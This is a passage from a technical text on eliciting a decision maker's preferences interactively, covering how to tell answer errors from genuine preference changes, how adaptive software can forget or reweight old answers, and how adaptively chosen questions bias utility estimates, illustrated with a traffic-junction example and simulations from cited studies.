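Errors that last for a whole block, such as a misread score, look just like changes of preference, which is another reason to vary how the scores are presented.

Memory can bias the result in either direction. If people remember an answer for a few minutes but not for a week, they look more consistent within blocks than they are, and random errors between blocks look like a change of preference. If they also remember last week's answers and repeat them, they can hide a real change.

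The effect of fatigue on the estimated change depends on which blocks contain repeats. In the last row, the analyst measured errors only while the person was fresh. With repeats in both blocks, disagreement within blocks would average 25%, and the estimated change would fall from 13% to 2%. Practice can likewise hide part of a real change. If errors fall from 20% to 10% and only the first block has repeats, a real change in 25% of preferences is estimated as 17%.

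Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, tested two such failures in simulations. When preferences could change within a block, the estimated error rates were too high, but the estimates of how often people held each pattern of preferences were fairly accurate. When people made more errors while holding one pattern than another, the method underestimated how often they held the error-prone one. Statistical tests detected both problems in simulated data sets of 10,000 blocks each, but an analyst with a few blocks from one person could easily miss them.

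### How many repeats are enough

Detecting a change in a quarter of someone's preferences takes more questions than most people will answer. The analyst needs about 117 repeated pairs within blocks and 117 between blocks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 18% disagreement within blocks from 34% between them at the 5% significance level. With 20 pairs of each kind, the chance is about 20%.

A complete reversal of preferences is much easier to detect. It raises disagreement between blocks to 82%, so about a dozen repeated pairs of each kind are enough. Data from similar people also help. If their answers had already established the 18% rate, the analyst would need only about 52 repeats between blocks to detect a change in a quarter of the preferences.

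Schramm tested how well the approach finds people who hold cyclic preferences about half the time when data are limited. Each simulated person answered three questions twice per block, giving 72 answers in 12 blocks or 144 in 24. In one set of simulations, a standard likelihood-ratio test found 40% of these people after 12 blocks and 56% after 24. A Bayesian model that also used information from other people found 69% and 76% when the group had 60 members, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the others. Finding cycles differs from finding changes in preference, but it also requires separating errors from true preferences.

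Birnbaum and Wan examined change more directly by comparing the answers from every pair of sessions. One of their tests checks whether answers differ more between sessions further apart in time, as they should if preferences drift. The other checks whether the number of reversals varies more across pairs of sessions than it would if the answers were independent. If a person's preferences change together, almost all the answers will differ between some pairs of sessions, while almost none will differ between others.

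In a simulation, people with a 10% error rate answered six questions in each of 20 sessions. Among 100 people whose preferences tended to persist from one session to the next, the variance test detected 69 and the time test 40. Among 100 whose preferences were drawn afresh each session, the variance test detected 99. The time test detected only 5, the number expected by chance, because such preferences have no trend over time. Even with 120 answers per person, the tests missed many of the people whose preferences changed slowly.

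Birnbaum also applied both tests to real data from 18 participants in an earlier gambling experiment. For 17 of them, choices differed more between sessions that were further apart, and the result was significant for nine. The researchers who had run the experiment disputed these tests.

Fitting a full model of how one person's preferences change takes even more data. Birnbaum and Wan suggest an experiment in which participants attend for an hour a week for 20 weeks, which would be impractical for choosing a timing plan for one junction.

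### Fixed, jumping and drifting preferences

Disagreement rates show that something changed, but not when. To find out when, the analyst can fit three models to the answers in the order they were given. In a fixed-utility model, the decision maker has the same weight w throughout. In a change-point model, they have one weight up to some answer and another afterwards. In a drift model, the weight at each answer equals the weight at the previous answer plus a small random step. All three can use the same response model to allow for errors.

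Suppose the decision maker compares B and C twelve times, spread over several blocks, and chooses each policy six times. The order of the answers might be BBBBBBCCCCCC or BCBCCBBCBCCB. If the person's utility is fixed and the errors are independent, both series are equally likely. The fixed utility that best fits either series is one where the person is indifferent between B and C, which gives each series a probability of 1 in 4,096.

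In an alternative model, the preference reverses once, at an unknown point, and 10% of answers are wrong. When we average over the 11 possible points and both directions, the first series is about 66 times more probable under this model than under indifference, and the second is about 156 times less probable. Using only the best point for the first series would have given a ratio of over 1,100, which exaggerates the evidence for a reversal.

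A drift is harder to recognise from a single pair, so it helps to compare several pairs. B and C tie when w is 1/2, B and D when it is 3/7, and B and E when it is 4/11. If w drifts from 0.6 to 0.4, B first loses to C and later to D, with mixed answers around each switch, but continues to beat E. If w jumps from 0.6 to 0.4, B starts losing to C and D at the same time. Random errors are also more common on close pairs, but they occur in no particular order.

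| Pattern of answers | Model it favours |
|---|---|
| Reversals are scattered, and as common within blocks as between them | Fixed utility |
| Several pairs reverse at once and stay reversed | Change point |
| Pairs reverse one after another, in the order of their switch points | Drift |
| Early answers are mixed, later ones agree | Fixed utility with falling errors, or learning |

Distant blocks can disagree more than nearby ones even if the preference jumped only once, because they are more likely to lie on opposite sides of the jump. To distinguish a jump from a drift, the analyst can compare blocks on the same side of the suspected jump. If the preference jumped, these blocks should disagree only as often as repeats within a block, but if it is drifting, they should disagree more often as the gap between them grows.

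A drift model that allows large steps can treat every mistake as a brief change of preference. Repeating questions within a block limits this problem because it shows how much disagreement to expect between answers when the preference has not changed.

Marketing researchers have used drifting utilities to analyse long surveys. *Dynamic Models Incorporating Individual Heterogeneity* lets each person's utility vary around a trend shared by the whole group. It lists learning, fatigue and boredom as reasons answers may change during a survey. A drift model's good fit is therefore weak evidence that people's values changed, because a bored person who starts looking only at the drivers' score would produce a similar trend.

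### When two types of question seem to disagree

Answers can also differ because the type of question changed. In a choice, people pick one of two options, while in a valuation they state the amount that would make the options equally good. Since the early 1970s, experiments have found that people often choose a safer gamble over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some researchers concluded that people construct their preferences for each task instead of having stable ones.

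*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that random error alone can produce such differences if one type of answer is noisier than the other. Suppose a gamble is always worth $18 to someone, but their errors have a standard deviation of $10 when they choose and $2 when they name a price. Offered $16 for certain instead of the gamble, they take the money 42% of the time, but they price the gamble below $16 only 16% of the time, so they appear more cautious when choosing. If the offer is $20, they take the money 58% of the time and price the gamble below $20 84% of the time, so they appear more cautious when naming a price.

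The usual test of stable preferences checks whether the same share of people favours the safer option in choices and in valuations. It is valid only under strong assumptions, such as equal noise in both tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead propose checking whether both shares lie on the same side of 50%. This requires errors to be symmetric, preferences to be spread symmetrically across people, and the two to be independent. Their test rejects stability only if the shares lie on opposite sides and each differs significantly from 50%. With 100 people per task, it would reject stability for shares of 60% and 40%, but not for 55% and 45% or for 60% and 90%.

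They applied both tests to 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies. More people favoured the safer option in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones. The usual two-sided test rejected equality in 67% and 55% of them, while the new test rejected stable preferences in only 20% and 12%.

Passing the new test is weak evidence of stability, because very different preferences can still put both shares on the same side of 50%. The recent studies allowed a stricter test because they collected choices and valuations from the same people. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groups of comparisons, assumed that preferences and errors are normally distributed, and estimated the average preference implied by the choices and by the valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groups,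 depending on the estimation method.

People were more cautious in their choices in about half the groups and in their valuations in the other half. They tended to be more cautious in choices when they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and more cautious in valuations when the gamble had three outcomes. Random error therefore explains much of what the usual test treats as instability, but probably not all of it. The stricter test could also have failed because its assumptions were wrong. The valuations were not quite symmetric, with a median $2.77 above the mean.

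Someone's stated valuation is a poor prediction of the price at which they would buy half the time. A person who names an unusually high price probably overstated their true value, which is likely to be closer to the average. If they then refuse to pay that price, they have not necessarily changed their mind.

An analyst should not compare last week's ratings with today's choices to find out whether a preference changed. Revised aspiration levels are no better evidence of a change, because people also revise them when they learn what is achievable.

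### Disguised repeats and a direct question

For an ordinary session, the analyst can choose six pairs of policies in advance, some close and some lopsided, and present each pair twice in each of two blocks, for a total of 24 answers. The first block should come after the decision maker has seen both ends of the front, and the second near the end of the session or on another day. Twenty-four answers are enough to detect a complete reversal of preferences, but not a change in a quarter of them.

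The repeats should be hard to recognise. The analyst can put other comparisons between them, swap the left and right policies, change the order of the scores and give the policies new labels each time. The policies and the type of question should stay the same. If the decision maker notices a repeat, the analyst should record this and give that repeat less weight.

If answers disagree about as often within blocks as between them, the analyst has no evidence of change and should keep using all the answers. If answers agree within each block but the preferences on several pairs reverse between blocks, the analyst should check whether a single shift in w would explain the reversals.

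The analyst should then ask about the difference, but only after all the repeats, because the question may make the decision maker try to be consistent. The analyst should not suggest an explanation, and could say, "In the first round, you twice chose the plan with 8 for drivers and 5 for pedestrians. In the second, you twice chose the one with 6 for drivers and 7 for pedestrians. What, if anything, is different now?" The decision maker might mention the new school, say that they had misread a score, or say that the two plans seem about equally good.

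People can also invent a plausible reason for a random mistake, so the analyst should test the explanation on a pair that was not among the repeats. For example, if the new school has lowered the decision maker's weight on drivers from 0.6 to 0.4, they should now choose D over A, whereas before they would have chosen A.

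## Adapting when preferences change during the session

Suppose the decision maker has lowered the weight on drivers from 0.6 to 0.4 because of the school beside the junction. The software has to forget some of its earlier evidence, but most of the old answers are still right. The change reverses only four of the ten possible comparisons between the five policies: B against C, B against D, A against D and A against E.

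### Ways to forget

A sliding window keeps only the latest few answers. Suppose the decision maker compares B and C many times, 13% of the answers are wrong, and the software recommends whichever policy won more often within the window.

| Answers in the window | Correct new answers needed to notice a reversal | Chance of favouring the wrong policy when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13% |
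| 3 | 2 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.3% |

A shorter window reacts faster to changes in preferences but is more sensitive to errors in the answers. The best length depends on how often the person's preferences change, which the analyst rarely knows.

Decaying weights reduce an old answer's influence gradually instead of removing it all at once. If the software multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by 0.8 whenever a new one arrives, an answer counts for 0.64 after two more questions and 0.11 after ten. The total weight of all the answers never exceeds that of five new ones, so the estimate is hardly more precise after fifty questions than after fifteen. The influence of old results on chess ratings fades in a similar way. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, a 2019 paper, describes how the Elo system provides a basic form of tracking by adjusting players' scores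 after every match.

Someone reviewing a finished session can also weight answers by how close they are in time to a chosen moment. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) describes estimating scores at a given time from a likelihood weighted this way. The estimate for the middle of a session can then use later answers as well as earlier ones.

A reset keeps every answer at full weight until a test detects a change, then drops the old answers. It loses no information while the preference is stable, unless the test raises a false alarm.

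The last option is to let the utility model change over time, as in the drift model for analysing repeated answers. Fahrmeir and Tutz did this for sports results in 1994, treating each team's strength as a hidden quantity that changes between matches. For the junction, suppose w can only be 0.6 or 0.4, and the decision maker has answered "B over C" six times. With an error rate of 13%, a model with a fixed weight needs seven answers of "C over B" before it favours 0.4. A model that allows a 5% chance of a switch between answers needs only two. The first of these answers raises the probability of 0.4 from about 1% to 29%, and the second raises it to 75%. If the second answer is "B over C" instead, the probability falls back to 6%, so a single mistaken answer has little effect.

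The 5% is a guess, and it matters in the same way as the length of a window. At 0.5%, the model needs three answers. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) makes few assumptions about how the scores change, but a dozen answers from one person are probably too few for such a flexible method.

### A fall in accuracy as the alarm

Battiti and Passerini (2009), in *Brain-Computer Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (BC-EMO)*, guided an evolutionary search with soft-margin ranking and refitted the utility function after each new ranking. They recognised that people's judgements change over time, but their method gives old and new rankings equal weight.

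Working with both of them, Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, added a way to detect and handle change. Before refitting the utility function, the software checks how well the old one predicts the new ranking. If its accuracy has fallen by more than 0.1, the software assumes that the preference has changed and multiplies the weight of all earlier answers by

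- 1 − fall, if the fall is below 0.5;
- 0, if the fall is 0.5 or more.

If the accuracy falls by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6, every earlier answer keeps 70% of its weight. The school would cause a fall of about this size at the junction, where a model with w = 0.6 gets only six of the ten pairs right once w is 0.4. If the decision maker had already ranked all five policies four times, the 40 old pairs would now count as 28, against ten new ones, so the old preference would still dominate the fit. A second fall of 0.3 would reduce the weight of those 40 pairs to 49%.

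The weight this rule gives to old answers can also drop abruptly. A fall of 0.4 leaves them with 60% of their weight, while a fall of 0.5 removes them entirely. With ten pairs, one answer can change the fall from 0.4 to 0.5.

After an alarm, the software uses only the newest ranking to choose the general shape of the utility function, then fits the function to all the reweighted answers. It also replaces the search population with random solutions. If the newly chosen model has an accuracy below 0.5, the software discards it and all the earlier answers, and searches without preferences until the next round.

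Campigotto tested this on a problem with two objectives and a Pareto front made of separate pieces. A simulated decision maker used five value functions in turn, switching after 300, 600, 900 and 1,200 generations of the search. The first function was a weighted sum, with weights of 0.2 on the first objective and 0.8 on the second. The others were curved and gave the first objective more and more importance, so the best solution jumped from one piece of the front to another. From generation 200, the decision maker ranked five or ten solutions every 100 generations.

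Over 500 runs, the unmodified method recovered from the first change but not from later ones, and its median error eventually passed 35%. The error is the percentage gap to the solution the search finds when it knows the true value function. With ten solutions per round, the extension's error mostly stayed within 10%, apart from a peak at the third change. The extension came within 1% of the best solution two rounds after the third change and two rounds after the fourth.

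These results show that the extension can follow large, sudden changes when it gets many answers. By generation 1,300, the simulated person had ranked ten solutions twelve times, far more than most people would tolerate. The experiment also did not vary how often the simulated person made mistakes, although the alarm looks weakest at handling them.

Ranking five solutions gives ten pairs, so each wrong pair lowers the accuracy by 0.1. It takes two wrong pairs to set off the alarm, and moving a single solution two places in the ranking reverses two pairs. If the old model had predicted every earlier pair correctly and 13% of the new pairs were wrong at random, the alarm would go off in 38% of rounds even if the person's preferences had not changed. If earlier answers had contained errors at the same rate, the recorded accuracy would be about 0.87, and it would take three wrong pairs to set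 off the alarm. False alarms would still occur in 13% of rounds, so at least one in eight rounds would be about twice as likely as none. Ranking ten solutions gives 45 pairs and reduces false alarms to about 3% of rounds, but takes the person much more effort.

### Why the search has to spread out again

At the junction, all five policies are already known, so the software only has to update w to recommend C instead of B. In a larger problem, the search may have stopped exploring the region that now matters. An evolutionary algorithm guided by the old utility function fills its population with solutions close to the old favourite. New solutions come from combining and altering these, so they tend to lie nearby. If the front has gaps, small steps may never lead to the new favourite, even with the correct utility function.

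One version in Campigotto's experiment fitted its model to the latest ranking alone but did not restart the population. Its error stayed above 30% between generations 900 and 1,200, even though the model used no outdated answers. The extension, which restarted the population, did much better. The two versions also weighted old answers differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of restarting, but it shows that discarding old answers was not enough.

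A narrow population also leads to poor questions. If every solution on the screen is close to B, the answers reveal little about how the decision maker would now judge D. Campigotto's method therefore searches without preferences when its new model predicts badly, because a spread of solutions from the whole front should make the next ranking more informative.

A random restart restores diversity but throws away good solutions, so the search has to find its way back to the front. An archive is a less drastic way to restore diversity. According to Shavarani and colleagues, *Improving Algorithm Response to Preference Changes in Multiobjective Optimisation Using Archives* (Taylor, Li and Chan, 2019) describes a method that stores earlier solutions and, after a change, adds those closest to the new region of interest to the population. This works only if the search has already visited that region,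 so the first phase of a session should cover the whole front. Algorithms also differ in how fast they respond to a change. In an abstract in SIGEVO's *TOC GECCO 2018 EMO* (2018), a list of conference papers, Taylor and Li propose a measure of this speed and use it to distinguish four algorithms that rely on reference points.

### When different objectives start to matter

Shavarani and colleagues look for a different sign of change. After each ranking, their software estimates which objectives the person cares about by checking which scores are related to the ranks. If this set includes an objective that the search is not currently optimizing, the software treats this as a change of preference.

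The study compared three ways of treating earlier rankings: keeping them all, dropping them after every round, and dropping them only when the software detects a change. The paper describes the last option as removing outdated or conflicting rankings, but its algorithm removes all earlier rankings, including those that still agree with the new one.

Their decision makers were also simulated. Each ranked five solutions per round for nine rounds, on problems with 4, 10 or 20 objectives, only two of which mattered at first. In the third round, the researchers mixed the scores of a relevant and an irrelevant objective, by amounts ranging from no change to a complete swap. They ran each setting 40 times.

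Using only the latest ranking always gave the worst results, even after a severe change, because this policy started afresh every round and five ranked solutions are too few to learn from. Dropping old rankings only after detecting a change gave the best final solutions at every level of change. During the session, its results were closer to those of keeping all rankings, and it did better in early rounds only when the change was severe.

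The reset also gave better final solutions when the preference had not changed, so some of its advantage must come from something other than adapting to changes.

This detector would miss the effect of the school at the junction. Both objectives still matter when w falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the set of relevant objectives stays the same. The detector can also raise false alarms. With five solutions and 18 irrelevant, independent objectives, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them ranks the solutions in exactly the person's order or its reverse.

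The detector can also make mistakes when the solutions lack diversity. Once the search has fully optimized an objective, all the solutions it shows may have the same score on it. The score is then unrelated to the person's ranking, and the detector may wrongly treat the objective as no longer important. Shavarani and colleagues added 1% random noise to such scores, which improved the results on two of their four problem types and made little difference on the others.

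They suggest that a future version could keep the earlier rankings that agree with the current preference. At the junction, this would keep six of the ten old comparisons. But it would be risky after a false alarm, because the software would keep the old answers that agree with the mistaken ones and delete the ones that could have corrected them.

### Forgetting only where predictions fail

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) takes a more selective approach to forgetting. Its system picks one of several chatbot replies for a user, learns from the user's rating of that reply, and tracks how certain it is about different features of replies. Suppose a user who liked short, formal replies starts to prefer long, formal ones. Ordinary forgetting would make the system less certain about both length and formality, although only the preference for length has changed.

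After each rating, PEARL reduces its uncertainty about the combination of features in the reply it chose. If its prediction error was larger than its recent average for that user, it then adds uncertainty about the same combination, in proportion to the square of the error. Its uncertainty can never exceed the level it had before seeing any data. PEARL is also more likely to try uncertain replies for users whose ratings it has been predicting badly. In theory, if only s of d independent features have changed, uniform forgetting has to add about d/s times as much total uncertainty to relearn them as forgetting only those features would.

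The test used real ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. The researchers trained the system on half the data, then simulated changes of preference by inverting all the ratings of some users, so that each one's favourite reply became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, when half the users had changed and the system had gone through the test data ten times.

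| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Reset all certainty when errors are high | 0.621 |
| Same exploration as PEARL, no forgetting | 0.616 |
| Uniform discounting, 0.1% per step | 0.614 |
| Always pick the reply with the best prediction | 0.601 |
| Uniform discounting, 1% per step | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 ratings | 0.560 |
| Pick at random | 0.542 |

When no preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always picking the best prediction scored 0.684, so selective forgetting cost almost nothing.

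The sliding window's poor result may be weak evidence about windows for a single decision maker. The window seems to cover all users together, and if so, even the longest one held less than one rating per user. The discounting results are more informative because they show the tradeoff directly. Discounting by 0.1% per step made almost no difference, while 1% per step made performance worse.

PEARL's advantage also depended on ten passes through the same recorded interactions, which is unrealistic for a session because users had only about three interactions each. On the first pass, always picking the best prediction beat PEARL by 1.3 points out of 100 when a quarter of the users had changed. There was no significant difference when half had changed, and PEARL led by 4.7 points when three quarters had.

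When the ratings of three quarters of the users changed gradually, PEARL ended 3.6 points ahead of always picking the option with the highest predicted rating, but only 0.2 points ahead of the version of PEARL without forgetting, so nearly all the benefit came from exploration. PEARL also gained almost nothing for the third of users whose ratings were hardest to predict before the change, because a change in their ratings was hard to distinguish from the usual prediction errors.

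PEARL's trigger, which adds uncertainty only after a surprising rating, made little difference to its score. A version that added uncertainty after every rating scored 0.637, close to PEARL's 0.641. The researchers also inverted all of a user's ratings, so they did not test the case PEARL was designed for, where someone changes only some of their preferences, for example about length but not formality.

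A separate simulation with ten artificial users and a fixed set of ten options shows why exploration matters. After all the preferences reversed, always picking the option predicted to be best scored 0.711, compared with 0.776 for picking at random and 0.848 for PEARL. The system that always followed its predictions kept choosing the option it had previously rated highest, and learned that this option was now bad but not which one was better. An interactive session can fail in the same way if the software shows only solutions that its old model rates highly.

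### Responding to an alarm

None of these experiments included a person whose preference changed during the session, so they cannot show how often an alarm would be right in practice. In a short session, it is safer for an alarm to prompt more questions than to delete answers automatically.

The system can require two alarms in a row before acting, without refitting the model in between. With ten pairs per round and 13% random errors, this lowers the chance of a false alarm from 13% to about 2%. A fall in w from 0.6 to 0.4 would still set off both alarms 92% of the time, but the person would get an outdated recommendation for one more round. A false alarm could still occur if the person misreads the same score in both rounds.

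The analyst can also ask the decision maker whether their preferences have changed. In *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues detect change automatically and then ask the user what kind of change occurred, on the assumption that the user knows. This is plausible in their setting, where an assistant learns how a user organises concepts. Campigotto notes, however, that decision makers may not notice that their preferences have changed. A "no" is therefore weak evidence against a change, but from "yes, because of the school" the analyst can work out which answers came before the event and which tradeoffs to ask about again.

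If the change seems real, the software should give the old answers less weight but keep them so that the analyst can restore them later. It should then bring back solutions from across the front before asking anything else. At the junction, it should next ask about pairs whose ranking the change would reverse, such as B and C, rather than about A and B.

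## Bias in the estimates from choosing questions adaptively

Choosing each question based on earlier answers saves time, but it also lets errors in those answers influence later questions. The estimated weights can then be wrong on average, even if the decision maker's preferences never change and their errors average zero. Statisticians call this problem endogeneity because the questions are determined by the process being studied.

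Most of the evidence comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people compare products with different features so that researchers can estimate how much they value each feature. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) studied Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program that had been widely used for over 25 years. The program uses rated comparisons, in which people say how much better one option is, not just which one they prefer. It chooses its questions by utility balance, showing two options whose estimated utilities are as close as possible.

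### How an error picks the next question

Suppose the city could give drivers a longer green light or pedestrians a longer crossing time. The decision maker values the longer green light at w₁ = 3 points and the longer crossing time at w₂ = 2. The software must estimate both values from two rated comparisons.

It first asks how much better the longer green light is than the longer crossing time. The answer is

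a = w₁ − w₂ + e,

where e is a random error that averages zero. The second question asks how much better a plan is with one of the improvements than without it. Utility balance picks the improvement that seems less valuable, because the two plans are then closer in estimated utility. The software therefore asks about the green light if a is negative and about the crossing time otherwise.

Suppose e is equally likely to be −2 or +2, and the second answer is exactly right.

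| Error | First answer | Second question is about | Estimate of w₁ | Estimate of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | Green light | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| +2 | 3 | Crossing time | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Average | | | 4 | 3 |

Both estimates are one point too high on average. If the software always asked about the green light second, its estimate of w₂ would be 4 or 0, which average to the correct value of 2. The adaptive rule keeps the overestimate of 4 but replaces the underestimate of 0 with a direct measurement.

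*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* proves this for any error distribution f with an average of zero. It assumes that w₁ is larger than w₂ but less than twice as large, which makes the first question the most balanced one available. Let d = w₁ − w₂. If e is at least −d, the software measures w₂ directly and calculates w₁ by adding a, so e ends up in the estimate of w₁. If e is below −d, the software measures w₁ directly and calculates w₂ by subtracting a, so −e ends up in the estimate of w₂. The average errors in the two estimates are therefore

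bias in w₁ = ∫ e f(e) de, over e ≥ −d,

bias in w₂ = −∫ e f(e) de, over e < −d.

The two integrals add up to zero because e averages zero, so the two biases are equal. They are positive whenever an error can be large enough to reverse the first answer. The same bias is a larger percentage of the smaller weight, so the estimated weights are also closer in ratio than the true ones. In the example, w₁ is overestimated by 33% and w₂ by 50%, and the green light's share of the total is estimated at 0.57 instead of 0.60.

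### The winner's curse

Hauser and Toubia compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders compete for something that is worth the same to all of them, the winner is usually someone who overestimated its value. Similarly, when software picks the smallest of many estimated utility gaps, that gap is probably an underestimate. The person's answer then tends to reveal a larger gap than the software predicted. If the better option also has more of the features, the software raises those features' weights to explain the answer. Questions in which the better option has fewer features have the opposite effect, but it is too weak to cancel the increase.

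To measure the bias, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents with the same preferences about ten features of a laptop bag. Each respondent first rated the features one by one and then answered 20 adaptively chosen comparisons. Every answer included a random error that averaged zero. The table shows four of the ten features, where price means a reduction from $100 to $70.

| Feature | True weight | Average estimate | Overestimate | True value | Estimated value |
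|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18.1% | $15 | $15 |
| Price | 20 | 23.6 | 18.0% | $30 | $30 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 10.8% | $75 | $70 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 11.6% | $150 | $142 |

If every weight were too high by the same percentage, the software would still rank the bags correctly. Only differences between the percentages distort the tradeoffs, and they are modest. After Hauser and Toubia rescaled the estimates to the correct total, the smallest weight was 5.6% too high and the largest 0.2% too low. These errors can still change a decision, because the estimates exaggerate the importance of price. A firm that could add the boot for $145 would wrongly conclude that customers would not pay for it.

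The most direct test of the explanation kept the adaptively chosen questions but simulated new answers, whose errors had played no part in choosing the questions. The average bias went from about 6.5 points to −0.48 and was no longer statistically significant. In a related simulation, the bias also disappeared when the software stopped balancing utilities.

The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. Hauser and Toubia warn that this growth could give the false impression that a person's preferences are changing. An analyst who plots the estimated weights over a session might see a drift caused entirely by the choice of questions.

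### Why the field difference is larger

Hauser and Toubia also looked at real respondents who had evaluated laptop bags. Of these, 88 had been randomly assigned to a fixed set of questions and 80 to the adaptive program. The estimated weights averaged 42% higher in the adaptive group. People in the adaptive group seemed willing to pay $27.91 for a handle, compared with $15.54 in the fixed group, so a $20 handle would seem worthwhile based on the adaptive estimates but not the fixed ones.

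The winner's curse probably explains only part of this difference. In the simulation, it raised the weights by 11% to 18%. It should also make every weight higher with adaptive questions, but three of the ten were lower in the adaptive group. The percentage differences were not significantly larger for small weights either, although ten noisy estimates are too few to rule out such a pattern.

The two groups were different people, and nobody knows their true weights. People may also spread their ratings over the whole scale, as Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested in 1991. If so, they would exaggerate small differences, and utility balance gives them many small differences to rate. The estimated errors were 16% larger in answers to the adaptive questions than in answers to the fixed ones, so the adaptive questions did not make people more accurate.

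A different selection effect appears when researchers combine many people's answers to estimate one set of weights for everybody. Suppose each person answers perfectly, and the second question is always about the improvement that person values less. The direct measurements of the green light's value then come only from people who care relatively little about it, so their average is too low. In a simulation with varied preferences, the combined estimates were 41% too low. Hauser and Toubia found a similar pattern in the real laptop-bag data when they combined the answers within each group. The adaptive weights were 53% lower than the fixed-question weights, although the individual estimates had averaged 42% higher. This effect matters to a city only if it surveys its residents rather than questioning a single decision maker.

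### When the selection rule drops out

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that the bias can be ignored once the data have been collected, if the analysis follows the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the information in the data about the weights is in the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data for each possible set of weights.

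In an adaptive session, the record contains questions x₁, x₂, … as well as answers y₁, y₂, …. If the first question is fixed in advance, the probability of the record for weights w is

P(y₁ | x₁, w) × Q(x₂ | x₁, y₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, w) × Q(x₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) × …

The P terms come from the response model, and the Q terms are the probabilities that the software asks each question. The software chooses questions using only the earlier questions and answers, without access to the true weights, so w does not appear in any Q term. Each Q term therefore multiplies the probability by the same number for every set of weights. It has no effect on which weights fit best, and it cancels out in Bayesian updating. The analyst can treat the questions as if they had been fixed from the start.

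This argument and the demonstration of bias are both correct. Suppose the first answer is −1, the software asks about the green light, and the second answer is 3. Someone with weights of 3 and 2 would produce this record if their first error was −2, and so would someone with weights of 3 and 6 whose first error was +2. If both kinds of people are equally common, w₂ averages 4 among those who produce this record, so 4 is the right estimate on average. The choice of the second question adds no information about which kind of person is answering, because the software would have asked it after any first answer of −1. But if the person with weights of 3 and 2 repeated the session many times, the estimates of w₂ would average 3, although the true value is 2.

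Bias is the average error of an estimate over many imaginary repetitions with the same true weights. Bayesian analysis estimates how plausible different weights are given one actual record. Someone designing a method for thousands of sessions has good reason to care about bias. An analyst with a single finished session can do little with an average over repetitions, but can use other knowledge, such as how common different weights are. If weights as high as 6 are rare, the starting probabilities should reflect this, and the estimate will move from 4 towards 2.

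Liu and colleagues do not deny that the bias exists. They give an example with three questions and true weights of 1 and 2 in a short version of their argument, which appeared in 2008 in conference proceedings published by Sawtooth Software, the company that sells Adaptive Conjoint Analysis. The average estimates were 1.198 and 2.406. Both are about 20% too high, but their ratio is almost exactly right, so adaptive questions can inflate the weights with little effect on the tradeoff between them.

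The argument holds only if the analysis includes all the data used to choose the questions. Hauser and Toubia's main simulation used the initial feature ratings to choose questions but left them out of the estimates. That omission cannot fully explain the bias, because the technical appendix reports a second simulation using the program's own estimation method, which includes those ratings. Its estimates were still 4.21 points too high on weights that averaged about 50.

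### Simple choices and missing answers

In most of the sessions described so far, people say only which of two policies is better. Near ties are more useful for these choices than for rated comparisons. Under the logistic model, the information in a choice is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 for a tie but only 0.09 if P is 0.9, which is one reason why polyhedral methods, such as the one in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004), favour near ties.

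When people rate how strongly they prefer one option to another, there is no advantage in asking about options they value almost equally, because their answers are just as informative when the difference is large. If all the questions are near ties, the answers show which combinations of features are worth the same, but show little about how much any of them is worth. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation, choosing near ties, known as utility balance, made the estimates 26.5% less efficient than using fixed questions.

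In a test on 200 simulated people, Hauser and Toubia found no significant difference in bias between fixed and adaptive simple choices when they used a polyhedral method. This is reassuring about that method, but adaptive choices can still produce biased estimates.

Suppose the decision maker chooses B over C 60% of the time, and the software asks a second time only if the first answer is C. The answers are a single B in 60% of sessions, C then B in 24%, and C twice in 16%. The share of Bs per session averages 0.6 + 0.24 × ½, or 72%. Pooling the answers from 100 such sessions, however, would give about 84 Bs out of 140, or 60%.

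The estimate from one session is biased, but the estimate from all the answers together approaches the truth as the number of sessions grows, a property statisticians call consistency. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend Liu and colleagues' argument from ratings to choices. They show that the estimates are consistent if the first questions do not depend on the person's preferences and the analysis includes every answer. This result is much more useful to a service with thousands of users than to an analyst with a dozen answers from one person.

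Leaving out early answers can make an estimator inconsistent. Suppose 100 people choose B over C 90% of the time and another 100 do so only 30% of the time, so the average is 60%. The software repeats the question only for people who chose C, and the analyst discards everyone's first answer as a warm-up. About 10 people from the first group and 70 from the second are asked again, and about 9 of the 10 and 21 of the 70 choose B. The analyst sees 30 Bs among 80 answers, or 37.5%, and adding respondents would not remove the bias. People who choose B less often are more likely to be asked again, and correcting for this requires the first answers.

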